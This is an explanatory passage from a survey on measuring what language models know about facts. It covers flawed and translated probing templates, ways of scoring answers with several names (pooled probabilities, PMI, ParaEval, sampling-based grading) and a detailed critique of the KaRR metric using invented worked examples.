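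Even a template with the right meaning can produce the wrong type of answer. LAMA uses "[X] was born in [Y]" for birthplaces, but Dong and colleagues found that most of GPT-2 XL's top ten continuations were dates or months. Wu and colleagues wanted the physicist Peter Grünberg's year of birth, but Llama 2 7B continued "Peter Grünberg was born in" with "Munich in 1939". A test that scored only the first word would mark this answer wrong, although the year is correct. Limiting the answers to a list, as ParaRel does, or using a more specific template avoids this problem.

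Other templates become ungrammatical when filled. ParaRel's "[X] is [Y] citizen" needs "French", but the data contain "France". A person would understand the result, but the probability a language model gives an answer depends on how well the word fits the sentence as well as on whether it is true. A wrong answer that fits better can therefore get a higher probability than the right one.

Hagström and colleagues measured how these faults affect consistency. The table shows their results for LLaMA 65B.

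| Fault | Example | Consistency with the fault | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject's name resembles the answer | Nokia N9, made by Nokia | 86% | 76% |
| One template of the pair is awkward | "is France citizen" | 62% | 77% |
| The answer fits the templates badly | "named after Sun" | 43% | 68% |

Each row covers only the three to nine relations where that fault was common. An awkward template may also differ from its partner in other ways, so grammar may not account for the full 15 points in the second row. The first fault makes a model look more consistent and the other two make it look less consistent, but there is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out. Hagström and colleagues suggest filtering out faulty items, but also argue that a good model should give the same answer despite errors this mild.

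### Templates in other languages

Translation adds more errors. In *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, Fierro and Søgaard (2022) translated ParaRel's templates with five programs to produce mParaRel, which covers 45 languages besides English. They kept Microsoft's translations and any others on which at least two programs agreed. Native speakers then reviewed half of the templates in 11 languages, judging 16% to be wrong and amending another 20%. The other languages had no human review.

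A multilingual version of BERT was 53% consistent in English and 43% consistent on average across languages. Correcting the templates raised consistency by only a point or two, and only in a couple of languages, which suggests that bad templates weren't the main cause of the gap. But the reviewers saw the templates with empty slots, and some errors appear only after a name is filled in. In Russian, for example, the verb in "was born" must agree with the person's gender, so a template with the masculine form is wrong for every woman.

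Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, tested how much such errors matter. They started with mLAMA, a version of LAMA that combines translated templates with names from Wikidata. For comparison, they filled in the English templates first and then translated the complete sentences with Google Translate. For four Slavic languages, they also had GPT-4o-mini translate the sentences, with instructions to keep Wikidata's names. The table shows how often Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, gave the right object a higher probability than up to 50 distractors.

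| Language | Filled template | Google Translate | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 51.2% | 58.6% | 54.5% |
| Czech | 57.9% | 67.0% | 61.5% |
| Ukrainian | 48.8% | 52.5% | 49.2% |
| Croatian | 70.7% | 70.4% | 65.3% |
| Spanish | 72.5% | 72.5% | – |
| Danish | 56.8% | 64.0% | – |
| Vietnamese | 58.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Indonesian | 54.7% | 78.6% | – |
| Chinese | 2.0% | 5.9% | – |

Translating whole sentences with Google Translate improved results in seven of the nine languages, so tests with filled templates probably underestimate what models know in those languages. Better grammar explains only part of the improvement, because the largest gains were in Vietnamese and Indonesian, which have few word endings to get wrong. Those gains came mostly from better translations of the relation. For example, mLAMA's Czech template for capital cities used the word for financial capital, and correcting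 it raised accuracy on "The capital of [X] is [Y]" from 52% to 89%.

Google Translate also sometimes added information, such as a note that *The Pianist* is a film. The GPT-4o-mini translations, which left less room for such additions, gained less than four points in three Slavic languages and lost five in a fourth, Croatian. These smaller changes may be closer to the effect of fluency alone.

Semenov and Sennrich conclude that fluency matters more than the choice of name, but their evidence about subjects' names comes mainly from small changes. For example, Russian Wikidata lists Tolstoy surname first, as on an official form, and switching to the ordinary order raised scores by one to six points, depending on the relation. They didn't test all the subjects' aliases because that would have taken too much computation. Their result is compatible with Nishida and colleagues' finding that models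 cope fairly well with minor variants of a name but much less well with pseudonyms and initials. A fair comparison would have to include pseudonyms and initials too.

Checking fluency automatically is also difficult. Semenov and Sennrich found that grammar checkers for Russian and Czech mostly caught spelling mistakes, and that a sentence's probability didn't reliably show whether it was fluent. A program that estimates translation quality did better, and larger increases in its scores generally came with larger increases in accuracy.

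### Examples in place of a template

Wu and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by leaving out the wording of the relation. Their prompt lists other subjects and objects with the same relation, and ends with the subject in question:

$$\sigma(x, r) = x_1\,y_1\,x_2\,y_2 \dots x_n\,y_n\,x$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the subject and object of example $i$, and $x$ is the subject whose object the model must supply. A prompt for Einstein's year of birth could be "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein". The model has to work out the relation from the examples.

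One example isn't enough to show the model which fact is wanted. Given "Albert Einstein 1879, Peter Grünberg", Llama 2 7B continued with 2007, the year Grünberg won a Nobel Prize. With four examples it gave his birth year, 1939, but when three of the four had wrong years, it gave 2007 again. Wu and colleagues settled on 50 examples. In a list of 200 Nobel laureates, replacing 40 with invented people hardly affected Mistral 7B's answers for the others, but giving 40 real laureates the wrong year made those answers much worse, so the method depends on accurate data.

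The table shows average accuracy for four open models on 12 relations. The first two columns use templates from LPAQA, without examples.

| How the model answers | Human-written templates | Templates from Wikipedia | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues the text freely | 45% | 32% | 61% |
| Chooses from 100 objects | 71% | 50% | 78% |

The advantage of examples over human-written templates shrinks from 16 points to seven when the model chooses from a list, so more than half of it comes from showing the model what type of answer to give. For the relation between a program and its original broadcaster, Wu and colleagues also inserted templates between the subjects and objects in the examples. The examples worked as well or better without templates. A template therefore seems to add little once a model has 50 examples, and the examples probably account for most of the gain.

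Examples can be ambiguous too. The right completion of "France Paris, Spain Madrid, Germany" is Berlin whether the relation is the capital or the largest city. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a right answer here doesn't show that the model knows the relation is called "capital", which a user would need it to know. Their method also uses only one name for each subject, so it doesn't test aliases.

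*Beyond Questions* (2026) asks the model to list facts about an entity as triples, rather than to answer fixed questions. This request can also be worded in different ways, so the study compares six forms of it. One asks for all the facts at once, while another asks for a list of relevant relations and then for the object of each. The model chooses its own words for the relations and objects, so whoever checks the list has to decide which wordings state the same fact.

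## How is an answer scored when it can itself be worded in several ways?

Subjects and objects both have aliases, but a scorer must treat them differently because the subject's name is part of the prompt, along with the template, while the object's name is part of the answer.

A model computes new probabilities for each prompt, so it can give "playwright" a probability of 0.9 under every name for the subject and every template. But the possible answers to a single prompt share a total probability of one. If "playwright" gets 0.9, "dramatist" can get at most 0.1, however well the model knows the fact. If the object has $m$ names, their average probability can't exceed $1/m$.

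In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the problem and measured it in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. After "The bar closed because", GPT-3 assigned "it was 3:30AM" a probability about 50 times lower than "it was 3 AM", although both are good reasons. The researchers then moved the reason into the prompt and scored "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so" and after "It was 3:30AM so". The two scores were almost the same, because the two times no longer competed for probability.

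### Adding up the names

Suppose a model gives these invented probabilities after "The occupation of Henrik Ibsen was:". Ibsen wrote plays and was not an actor.

| Answer | Probability | Right? |
|---|---|---|
| actor | 0.35 | No |
| playwright | 0.30 | Yes |
| dramatist | 0.12 | Yes |
| writer of plays | 0.03 | Yes |
| Everything else | 0.20 | – |

A scorer who looks only for "playwright" compares 0.30 with 0.35 and marks the model wrong. Taking the most probable of the right names gives the same result, since that name is "playwright". Adding up the right names gives 0.45, so the model passes. With $A(o)$ for the set of names of object $o$, the pooled probability is:

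$$P(o \mid q) = \sum_{a \in A(o)} P(a \mid q)$$

The sum means that if the model answered this prompt many times, it would give one of the three right answers 45% of the time.

The different wordings of each wrong answer need to be pooled too. If other names for an actor, such as "stage performer", account for more than 0.10 of the remaining 0.20 probability, the wrong occupation has a higher total than the correct one after all.

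Sometimes a tester can tell that aliases won't matter. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out that unlisted wordings can't change the winner if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If the options here are "playwright" and "actor", all other strings have a total probability of 0.35 and the gap is 0.05, so the aliases could matter. If the model had given "playwright" 0.60 and "actor" 0.30, the other strings would total only 0.10, less than the gap of 0.30, so no list of aliases could reverse the result.

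### When one name begins another

Adding up the probabilities of an answer's names gives too high a total when one name is the start of another. Suppose "New York" has a probability of 0.60 as the start of an answer, and "City" follows it half the time. "New York City" then has a probability of 0.30, and the two add up to 0.90. But the 0.60 already includes every answer that starts with "New York", so the sum counts "New York City" twice. With other figures, the sum could exceed one.

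Dropping the longer name avoids the double counting, but it also credits the model for "New York Times". It is better to multiply each name's probability by the probability that the answer ends there. If the model stops after "New York" 40% of the time and always stops after "New York City", the two complete answers have probabilities of 0.24 and 0.30, which add up to 0.54. The remaining 0.06 of the probability of "New York" belongs to continuations such as "New York Times". In ordinary text a name can end with a full stop, a comma or a new line, so the scorer has to include all of these endings.

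### Correcting for length and rarity

Pooling requires a list of names, which a tester may not have. Two older corrections try to score a single name fairly without one.

The simpler correction divides the logarithm of the answer probability by the number of tokens, $n$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\log P(a \mid q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Using the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead of their product keeps a long name from scoring lower just because it is long, but it can overcorrect. For example, a wrong name might have four tokens, where the first has a probability of 0.04 and the rest are certain to follow. The model would give this answer 4% of the time, yet its geometric mean is 0.45, higher than that of a correct one-token answer with a probability of 0.30.

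Dividing by the number of tokens also makes the score depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) gives an extreme example with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English. Scores averaged over tokens make GPT-2 look better at Russian than at English, because its tokenizer breaks Russian text into many small pieces, which increases the number the score is divided by. However, on a grammar test where guessing would give about 50%, GPT-2 scored 97% in English and 43% in Russian.

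Counting characters or bytes instead of tokens makes the score depend on the script rather than the tokenizer. Chinese came last of ten languages by either count because it uses few characters per sentence. This problem mostly disappears within one language.

The other correction compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after a baseline prompt $b$ that leaves the question out, such as "the answer is:". The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

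$$\mathrm{PMI}(a, q) = \log \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid b)}$$

To see why this can help with synonyms, split the probability of a name into the probability of its meaning, $c$, and the probability of choosing that name for it:

$$\frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid b)} = \frac{P(c \mid q)\,P(a \mid c, q)}{P(c \mid b)\,P(a \mid c, b)}$$

If the model uses "playwright" and "dramatist" in the same proportions with and without the question, the second factors cancel. Both names then get the same score, even if one is rarer. The factors don't fully cancel when the question makes one name more likely, as a question in slang might.

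PMI measures how much the question raises an answer's probability, not how probable the answer is. A rare wrong name that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100. A right name that rises from 0.01 to 0.30 has a ratio of only 30 and loses, although a user would see it far more often. (KaRR also compares probabilities with and without parts of the prompt.)

Holtzman and colleagues tested these scores on multiple-choice questions. The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 on four of their tests.

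| Test | Raw probability | Divided by tokens | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

PMI did best on most of the tests, but no scoring method was best on all of them. In HellaSwag, where the model picks the ending of a passage, many wrong endings are odd even without the passage, and PMI discards that clue. In ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, many right answers are stock phrases, and PMI removes the advantage they get from being common.

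Holtzman and colleagues attribute PMI's advantage mainly to its removal of competition between wordings, but their own experiment supports this only weakly. They moved the answers of a whole test into the prompt, as in the bar example, which eliminated that competition. If competition had been the main problem, results with raw probability should have improved about as much as they did from switching to PMI on the original questions. Across eight model sizes, they improved by an average of 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.9 from switching to PMI. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the rearranged questions were less natural, which could hide some of the improvement.

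### Unequal synonyms

The three right answers about Ibsen have very different probabilities, and researchers disagree about whether this is a fault in the model. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) assume that paraphrases in one language carry the same information, so a model should give them roughly the same score. *Apples to Apples?* rejects this assumption on the grounds that paraphrases rarely mean exactly the same thing. For example, "Do you know how to play chess?" asks about a skill, while "Can you play chess?" may also ask whether a board is available or whether this is a suitable moment.

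Even exact synonyms needn't be equally probable. People write "playwright" much more often than "writer of plays", and a good predictor of text should reflect that. A low probability for "writer of plays" is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't know Ibsen's job. A tester can reasonably expect a model to do well with every name for the subject, since that is possible, but not to give every name for the object a high probability.

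The sum should include only wordings that mean the same as the correct answer. "Writer" is true of Ibsen but less specific than "playwright", so including it would let a model pass without knowing that Ibsen wrote plays.

### Two models trained on the same documents

It's hard to say whether a scoring rule is fair without knowing what the model knows. In June 2026, a team at Meta tried to get around this by training models on the same information in different words. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, they describe training an English model on educational web pages and a Spanish model on a machine translation of those pages, at each of three sizes (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters). Each language had its own tokenizer, with about the same number of characters per token.

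If the two models know the same things, a fair test should give them the same score. The table shows the 1-billion-parameter models' scores on ARC-Easy, each tested in its own language.

| Scoring method | English | Spanish | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 71.6% | 66.3% | +5.3 |
| Divided by characters | 66.6% | 60.7% | +5.9 |
| Divided by tokens | 65.7% | 57.7% | +8.0 |
| PMI | 61.2% | 56.9% | +4.4 |
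| Model writes its own answer | 33.1% | 33.2% | −0.1 |

Dividing by length widened the gap, and PMI narrowed it only slightly. The gap vanished when the models wrote their own answers.

The last row isn't fully comparable with the others, though. In the first four, the Spanish model read its questions with the English cue words "Question:" and "Answer:" and saw no worked examples. In the last, it saw five examples in Spanish. With five examples and Spanish cue words, the raw-probability gap fell from 5.3 points to 1.8, so about two thirds of it came from the prompt rather than from the wording of the answers. (The average over three training runs was 2.3.)

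The team's method for the rest, ParaEval, gives each option several wordings and scores it by the most probable one:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \, \max_j \, P(a_i^{(j)} \mid q)$$

Here $a_i^{(j)}$ is wording $j$ of option $i$. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote five alternative wordings for each option, including the wrong ones. Both right and wrong answers must be reworded, because rewording only one kind shifts accuracy. Rewording only the right answer raised the English model's accuracy by 8 points at the smallest size and about 14 at the larger sizes, where the questions were harder. Rewording only the wrong answers lowered it by 12 to 13 points.

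ParaEval reduced the gap between English and Spanish accuracy on every test, with five examples and native cue words used throughout. The figures below are English minus Spanish, in percentage points.

| Test | 1B, original wording | 1B, ParaEval | 8B, original wording | 8B, ParaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | +2.3 | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | +1.1 | 0.0 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| HellaSwag | +0.8 | −0.2 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
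| MMLU | +2.7 | +0.5 | +3.4 | +0.4 |

To rule out differences between the languages, the team also trained a second English model on text translated into Spanish and back. It scored 2.3 points below the original English model on ARC-Easy and 4.4 points below on HellaSwag. With ParaEval, the gap on ARC-Easy shrank to 0.1 points, and the second model led by 1.3 points on HellaSwag.

ParaEval can lower scores as well as raise them. For the smallest English model on ARC-Easy, it turned 102 wrong answers into right ones and 149 right answers into wrong ones. In one of the gains, a question about identifying a mineral, the right option, "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", had a log-probability of −28.9, below the −11.6 of "Weigh the mineral". Claude's rewording of the right option, "Streak test", scored −10.6, which made it about 90 million times more probable than the original wording,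 and it became the model's answer.

The team counts this as knowledge that awkward wording had hidden, but rewording can also make a question easier. "Streak test" is the technical name of a method for identifying minerals, and a model could connect the name with minerals without knowing what the test involves. The original option required the model to recognize the procedure.

The team also compared the best-wording rule with two other rules. The gaps below are for ARC-Easy at the smallest size and ARC-Challenge at the larger sizes.

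| How the wordings combine | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable wording | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Sum of probabilities | +0.6 | +1.4 | +1.1 |
| Average log-probability | +4.8 | +6.0 | +4.1 |

Averaging was worse than using the original wording alone. This is expected when answers compete, because each unlikely wording lowers the average even if the model gives a high probability to another wording of the same answer.

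The team describes both the sum and the average as measures of how robust a model is to all phrasings. That fits the average but not the sum, since a single wording can make the sum high. The English models had slightly higher accuracy with the sum than with the best-wording rule at all three sizes in this table. The best-wording rule is more practical when the list of wordings is arbitrary, because adding several unlikely wordings to one option barely changes its score. For facts with a good list of aliases, the sum better reflects what the model would answer, as the Ibsen example shows.

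The experiment assumes that models trained on the same documents know the same facts. But translation can lose information, and three language models that checked 500 translated documents gave them an average of 4.4 out of 5 for completeness. Two models can also learn different amounts from the same information, as Allen-Zhu and Li found with their biographies. So part of the original gap could reflect a real difference in knowledge. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that the score is more accurate, since random grading would produce no gap. ParaEval clearly doesn't grade at random, but the experiment has no independent measure of what each model knows.

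On HellaSwag, the results also depend on which model writes the alternatives. Claude's wordings cut the largest models' gap from 1.6 points to 0.5, while GPT's cut it only to 1.4 and Gemini's to 1.5. On ARC-Challenge and MMLU, all three models' wordings reduced the gap by similar amounts. Team members checked only 20 rewordings in each language to see whether the meaning was preserved.

For four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, ParaEval reduced the gaps between English and Spanish by only 14–32%. Those models were trained on much more English than Spanish, so a large part of the remaining gap may be a real difference in knowledge.

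TriviaQA, a trivia test in which the model writes a short answer, is closer to a test of fact triples. For this test, the team improved the prompts and added accepted answers to the list. The gap fell from 6.1 points to 2.2 for the largest models but was still 6.6 for the 3-billion-parameter models. When language models judged the answers instead, all the gaps fell below two points, which suggests that the lists still lacked many acceptable names.

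### The same statement as fact and as falsehood

PMI removes the question to get its baseline. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, keep the whole statement and change what comes before it. They compute the probability of a statement $y$ after a text that introduces it as factual, and again after a text that introduces it as non-factual. They call the difference contrastive factual evidence:

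$$E(y) = \log P(y \mid \text{factual}) - \log P(y \mid \text{non-factual})$$

Suppose "Ibsen was a dramatist" is a quarter as probable as "Ibsen was a playwright" under both introductions. That ratio cancels, so the two statements get the same score. The choice of wording affects the score only if the ratio differs between the introductions.

The researchers tested this on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages, using models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how often a random true statement scored higher than a random false one; guessing would give 50%. The probability under the factual introduction alone gave 63%, and the difference between the two gave 69%. Dividing by length hardly changed the results. Asking the models directly whether each statement was true also gave 69%.

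The method worked best in English, at 78%, and was not much better than guessing in Hindi (58%) and Thai (60%). Canceling the effects of wording can't help much if the model barely distinguishes true statements from false ones. The experiment compared translations of each statement rather than several wordings in one language, so it doesn't directly show that "dramatist" and "playwright" would get similar scores.

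Srey and colleagues also convert the score into a probability that the statement is true, which requires assuming what share of the statements are true. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the average gap between the stated probability and the actual share of true statements was about 0.1. In the most lopsided sets, the gap was 0.4 before they corrected the assumption. A test that pairs each right object with many distractors would also be lopsided, because most of its statements would be false.

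### When the model returns only text

When a model's probabilities are hidden, an evaluator can instead sample several answers and count the correct ones. This count combines different names for the same answer, because "playwright" and "dramatist" both add to the total if the grader accepts them. The grader then has to identify which names are acceptable.

Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, used this method on 791,060 facts about Arab culture. They asked five open models (8 to 120 billion parameters) one question per fact in Arabic and one in English, and sampled eight answers to each question. They classed a fact as known if at least 75% of the answers were right, weak if at least 25% but less than 75% were, and unknown otherwise.

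When researchers added aliases to the accepted answers in a pilot with 200 facts, the number of facts counted as known in English rose from 6 to 30. The original answers were in Arabic, so much of the increase probably came from accepting English names at all. Further aliases would probably raise the count less in a test that already had an English label for each answer.

The aliases came from Wikipedia's redirects and its links between Arabic and English articles, which covered 174,310 of the facts. For the rest, a language model that wasn't being tested wrote other versions of the right answer. The grader ignored minor spelling differences and looked for any accepted name within the tested model's answer. It rejected answers that hedged, and it ignored any name that already appeared in the question.

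Even with these aliases, the grader rejected some right answers. Aijaz and colleagues had other language models judge a sample of answers by meaning. The grader's estimated error rate was between 4.6% and 13.4%, depending on the model under test, and most of the errors were of this kind. Looking for a name within an answer can also make a grader accept wrong answers. A grader that accepts "New York" would also accept "New York Times", unless it checks where the name ends.

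Eight samples give only a rough estimate of a probability. If the samples are independent and the probability is 0.45, as in the Ibsen example, the fact would count as weak 85% of the time, known 9% and unknown 6%, with no change in the model. When Aijaz and colleagues drew new samples from one model for 5,004 facts, 98.9% of the unknown facts and 93.3% of the known ones kept their label, but only 59.6% of the weak ones did. A single sample was usually enough to identify an unknown fact, partly because most of the facts were unknown to every model.

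The sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, also affects the score. A temperature of one leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures shift probability toward the most probable tokens. In the Ibsen example, the right names together are 1.29 times as probable as "actor". If each answer were a single token, a temperature of 0.7, which Aijaz and colleagues used, would reduce this ratio to 1.05. At a temperature of zero, the model would always answer "actor". Low temperatures therefore lower the score of a model that spreads its probability over several right names.

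Repeated sampling also doesn't replace testing different phrasings, because it only shows how much the answer varies under one prompt. A new name for the subject can shift all the answers at once.

Comparing the answers to different phrasings raises the problem of synonyms again. Under Elazar and colleagues' definition of consistency, "playwright" and "dramatist" don't match. Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, replaced the exact match with a function $f$ that scores how well two answers agree in meaning:

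$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} f(y_i, y_j)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the answers to $n$ phrasings of a question. The researchers tried several functions on small models of the time and compared the results with three people's judgments of 903 pairs of answers. A function that checks whether one answer implies the other had a correlation of 0.70 with those judgments, compared with 0.32 for counting shared words.

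They also found that random sampling makes a model look less consistent. By the implication measure, GPT-3 was 42.5% consistent when it always chose the most probable token and 32.0% consistent when it sampled. An experimenter who samples only one answer per phrasing will therefore mistake some of this randomness for sensitivity to wording. To separate the two, the experimenter needs several samples per phrasing.

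## How does the Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio score a fact?

Dong and colleagues use the Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio (KaRR) to cover many names and templates together. It extends the comparison behind PMI, which leaves out the whole question. KaRR makes one comparison that leaves out only the relation and another that leaves out only the subject.

### Leaving out the relation or the subject

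In medicine, a risk ratio compares how often something happens to people with and without an exposure. If 6% of exposed people and 2% of unexposed people fall ill, the ratio is 3. In KaRR, the exposure is a prompt that names the relation or the subject, and the event is the model producing the object.

For the fact (William Shakespeare, occupation, playwright), the relation ratio starts from the probability of "playwright" after prompts such as "Shakespeare worked as a". It divides this by the average probability of "playwright" after prompts that combine Shakespeare with other relations, such as "Shakespeare married a". The subject ratio keeps the occupation and changes the person, as in "Dante worked as a" and "Thomas Edison worked as a". With $s$, $r$ and $o$ for the subject, relation and object:

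$$\mathrm{KaRR}_r = \frac{P(o \mid s, r)}{P(o \mid s)} \qquad \mathrm{KaRR}_s = \frac{P(o \mid s, r)}{P(o \mid r)}$$

KaRR is the geometric mean of the two ratios:

$$\mathrm{KaRR} = \sqrt{\mathrm{KaRR}_r \times \mathrm{KaRR}_s} = \frac{P(o \mid s, r)}{\sqrt{P(o \mid s)\,P(o \mid r)}}$$

The logarithm of KaRR is therefore the average of two PMI scores. Dong and colleagues count a fact as known if its KaRR is above 22, and a model's overall score is the percentage of facts that pass.

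Each ratio discounts a different kind of guess. If a model gives "America" as everyone's birthplace, $P(o \mid r)$ is high and the subject ratio stays near 1. If it tends to write "playwright" after anything about Shakespeare, $P(o \mid s)$ is high and the relation ratio is low. But a model can still score well by guessing from a name. If it guesses Jean Marais's native language from his name, "French" becomes more probable when a prompt both names him and mentions a native language, so both ratios rise.

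### From hidden facts to visible text

Dong and colleagues connect a fact with the text that expresses it using a graphical model, a diagram of which variables depend on which. The subject, relation and object are hidden variables that are observed through three kinds of text.

| Text | What it expresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | The subject | Swan of Avon |
| $\beta$ | The subject and relation | Swan of Avon worked as a |
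| $\gamma$ | The subject, relation and object | Swan of Avon worked as a dramatist |

Each $\beta$ is one phrasing. To find $P(o \mid s, r)$, the experimenter first takes a single phrasing, $\beta_k$, and adds up the probabilities of all the object's names after it. This is the pooled probability from the Ibsen example, written here as $P(o \mid \beta_k)$. The next step is a weighted average over all the phrasings:

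$$P(o \mid s, r) = \sum_k P(\beta_k \mid s, r)\,P(o \mid \beta_k)$$

The weights come from the model itself. Writing $P_M(\beta_k)$ for the probability that the model gives to the text of the prompt, the paper's appendix sets:

$$P(\beta_k \mid s, r) = \frac{P_M(\beta_k)}{P(s, r)}$$

This leaves $P(s, r)$, the probability that a text is about this subject and this relation, which nobody can read off a language model. Two assumptions remove it. One is that subject and relation are independent as long as the object is unknown, so $P(s, r) = P(s)\,P(r)$. The other is that all subjects are equally likely, and all relations too. To write the result compactly, let $W$ be the weighted sum before the division by $P(s, r)$:

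$$W(s, r, o) = \sum_k P_M(\beta_k)\,P(o \mid \beta_k)$$

The ratios then compare $W$ for the tested fact with its average over $K$ sampled subjects $s_u$ or $K$ sampled relations $r_u$:

$$\mathrm{KaRR}_s \approx \frac{W(s, r, o)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_u W(s_u, r, o)} \qquad \mathrm{KaRR}_r \approx \frac{W(s, r, o)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_u W(s, r_u, o)}$$

Averaging over every subject in the data would take far too long, so Dong and colleagues set $K$ to 4. When they tried smaller values, the scores agreed only weakly with human judgment, and larger values improved the agreement.

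Four people is still a small sample. Suppose one of them is also a playwright, and the model gives "playwright" a probability of 0.9 for that person. With equal weights, $P(o \mid r)$ is then at least 0.225, and the subject ratio can't exceed 4.4. To pass the threshold, the fact would need a relation ratio of about 109. With four different people in the sample, the same fact might pass easily.

The two assumptions are also unrealistic. Independence implies that a river is as likely to have an occupation as a person is. Treating all subjects as equally likely affects the score more, because $W$ includes the probability of the prompt's own text, and some names are far more common than others. Suppose a model gives "lawyer" a probability of 0.01 for a celebrity and for each of the four sampled people, but assigns 100 times more probability to the text of the prompts about the celebrity. By its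 definition, the subject ratio should be 1, since naming the celebrity doesn't change the probability of "lawyer", but the formula gives 100. For an obscure person in a sample of famous ones, the formula gives a ratio that is too low. The relation ratio has the same problem when one relation has more common wordings than another.

This follows from the formula as printed in the appendix. An experimenter could avoid it by rescaling the weights for each subject and relation to add up to one, which the weighted average requires anyway. The README for Dong and colleagues' released code describes separate steps for computing the probabilities and the final score, but does not mention this rescaling.

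### How one phrasing can outweigh the others

Even with weights that add up to one, the weighted average is much less strict than a test that requires a correct answer under every name. The table shows invented figures for four phrasings of the Shakespeare fact. The last column gives the total probability of "playwright" and its synonyms.

| Phrasing | Weight | Probability of the right object |
|---|---|---|
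| William Shakespeare worked as a | 0.900 | 0.400 |
| The occupation of William Shakespeare was | 0.080 | 0.350 |
| Swan of Avon worked as a | 0.015 | 0.001 |
| The occupation of Swan of Avon was | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The weighted average is 0.388, although the model almost never gives the right answer under the nickname. If the model did as well under the nickname as under the ordinary name, the average would rise only to 0.396, and KaRR would rise by 2% with the same baselines. The same improvement would raise an unweighted average from 0.188 to 0.375.

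Real weights could be even more unequal. Each extra word tends to reduce a prompt's weight, and an unusual nickname can reduce it by several orders of magnitude, so a short, common phrasing may determine nearly the whole score.

Dong and colleagues see weighting prompts by frequency as an advantage, arguing that plain averages work poorly because some prompts are much more frequent than others. If users worded their questions in the same proportions as the model's training text, the weighted average would estimate how often they get the right answer. But Dong and colleagues also present KaRR as a measure of reliability, meaning whether the model answers correctly under varied prompts. Their opening example is a model that fails on "Swan of Avon", a failure that a weighted average can miss.

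### Three facts and a threshold of 22

Three invented facts about people's occupations show how the ratios work. The baselines are $P(o \mid s)$, computed for the same person with other relations, and $P(o \mid r)$, computed for the same relation with other people.

| Occupation | $P(o \mid s, r)$ | $P(o \mid s)$ | $P(o \mid r)$ | Relation ratio | Subject ratio | KaRR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
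| Glassblower | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 40 | 20 | 28.3 | Known |
| Politician | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 6 | 2 | 3.5 | Unknown |
| Lawyer | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 500 | 1 | 22.4 | Known |

The Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio (KaRR) measures how much the probability of the right answer rises, not how high it is. A fact about a glassblower can therefore count as known when the model answers correctly only once in 50 attempts, while a fact about a politician can count as unknown even though the model answers correctly in 60% of attempts.

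KaRR discounts common answers because a model that calls most people politicians will often be right about a politician by luck, whereas it's unlikely to connect a person with glassblowing unless it has learned something about that person. But the discount is so heavy that some facts can't pass at all. Since $P(o \mid s, r)$ is at most 1, KaRR can't exceed 1 divided by the geometric mean of the baselines. For the politician, this limit is 5.8. A score of 22 is possible only if the geometric mean is below about 4.5%, so a model could give a correct but common object a probability of 1 and still fail.

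The lawyer example shows a different weakness, because the fact passes even though the model has shown no knowledge of the person's occupation. "Lawyer" is exactly as probable for this person as for the average person, but it is 500 times more probable after "worked as a" than after prompts about marriages or birthplaces, as one would expect of any occupation. The geometric mean lets the large relation ratio make up for the subject ratio of 1. Requiring each ratio to pass its own threshold would exclude this case.

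KaRR also never compares the right object with other objects. In the glassblower example, KaRR would be the same even if the model gave "painter" a probability of 0.5. Semenov and Sennrich count a fact as known only if the right object is more probable than every distractor. The model would fail that test for the glassblower if "painter" were among the distractors, but it would pass for the politician because no distractor could have a probability above 0.4. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) is stricter and reserves its top category for facts whose answer probability exceeds a threshold above 0.5 in every phrasing.

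Sampling would also reverse KaRR's results. If an experimenter drew eight answers with the probabilities above and applied the 75% rule of Aijaz and colleagues, the glassblower fact would count as unknown 99% of the time. The politician fact would count as known 32% of the time and as weak 68%.

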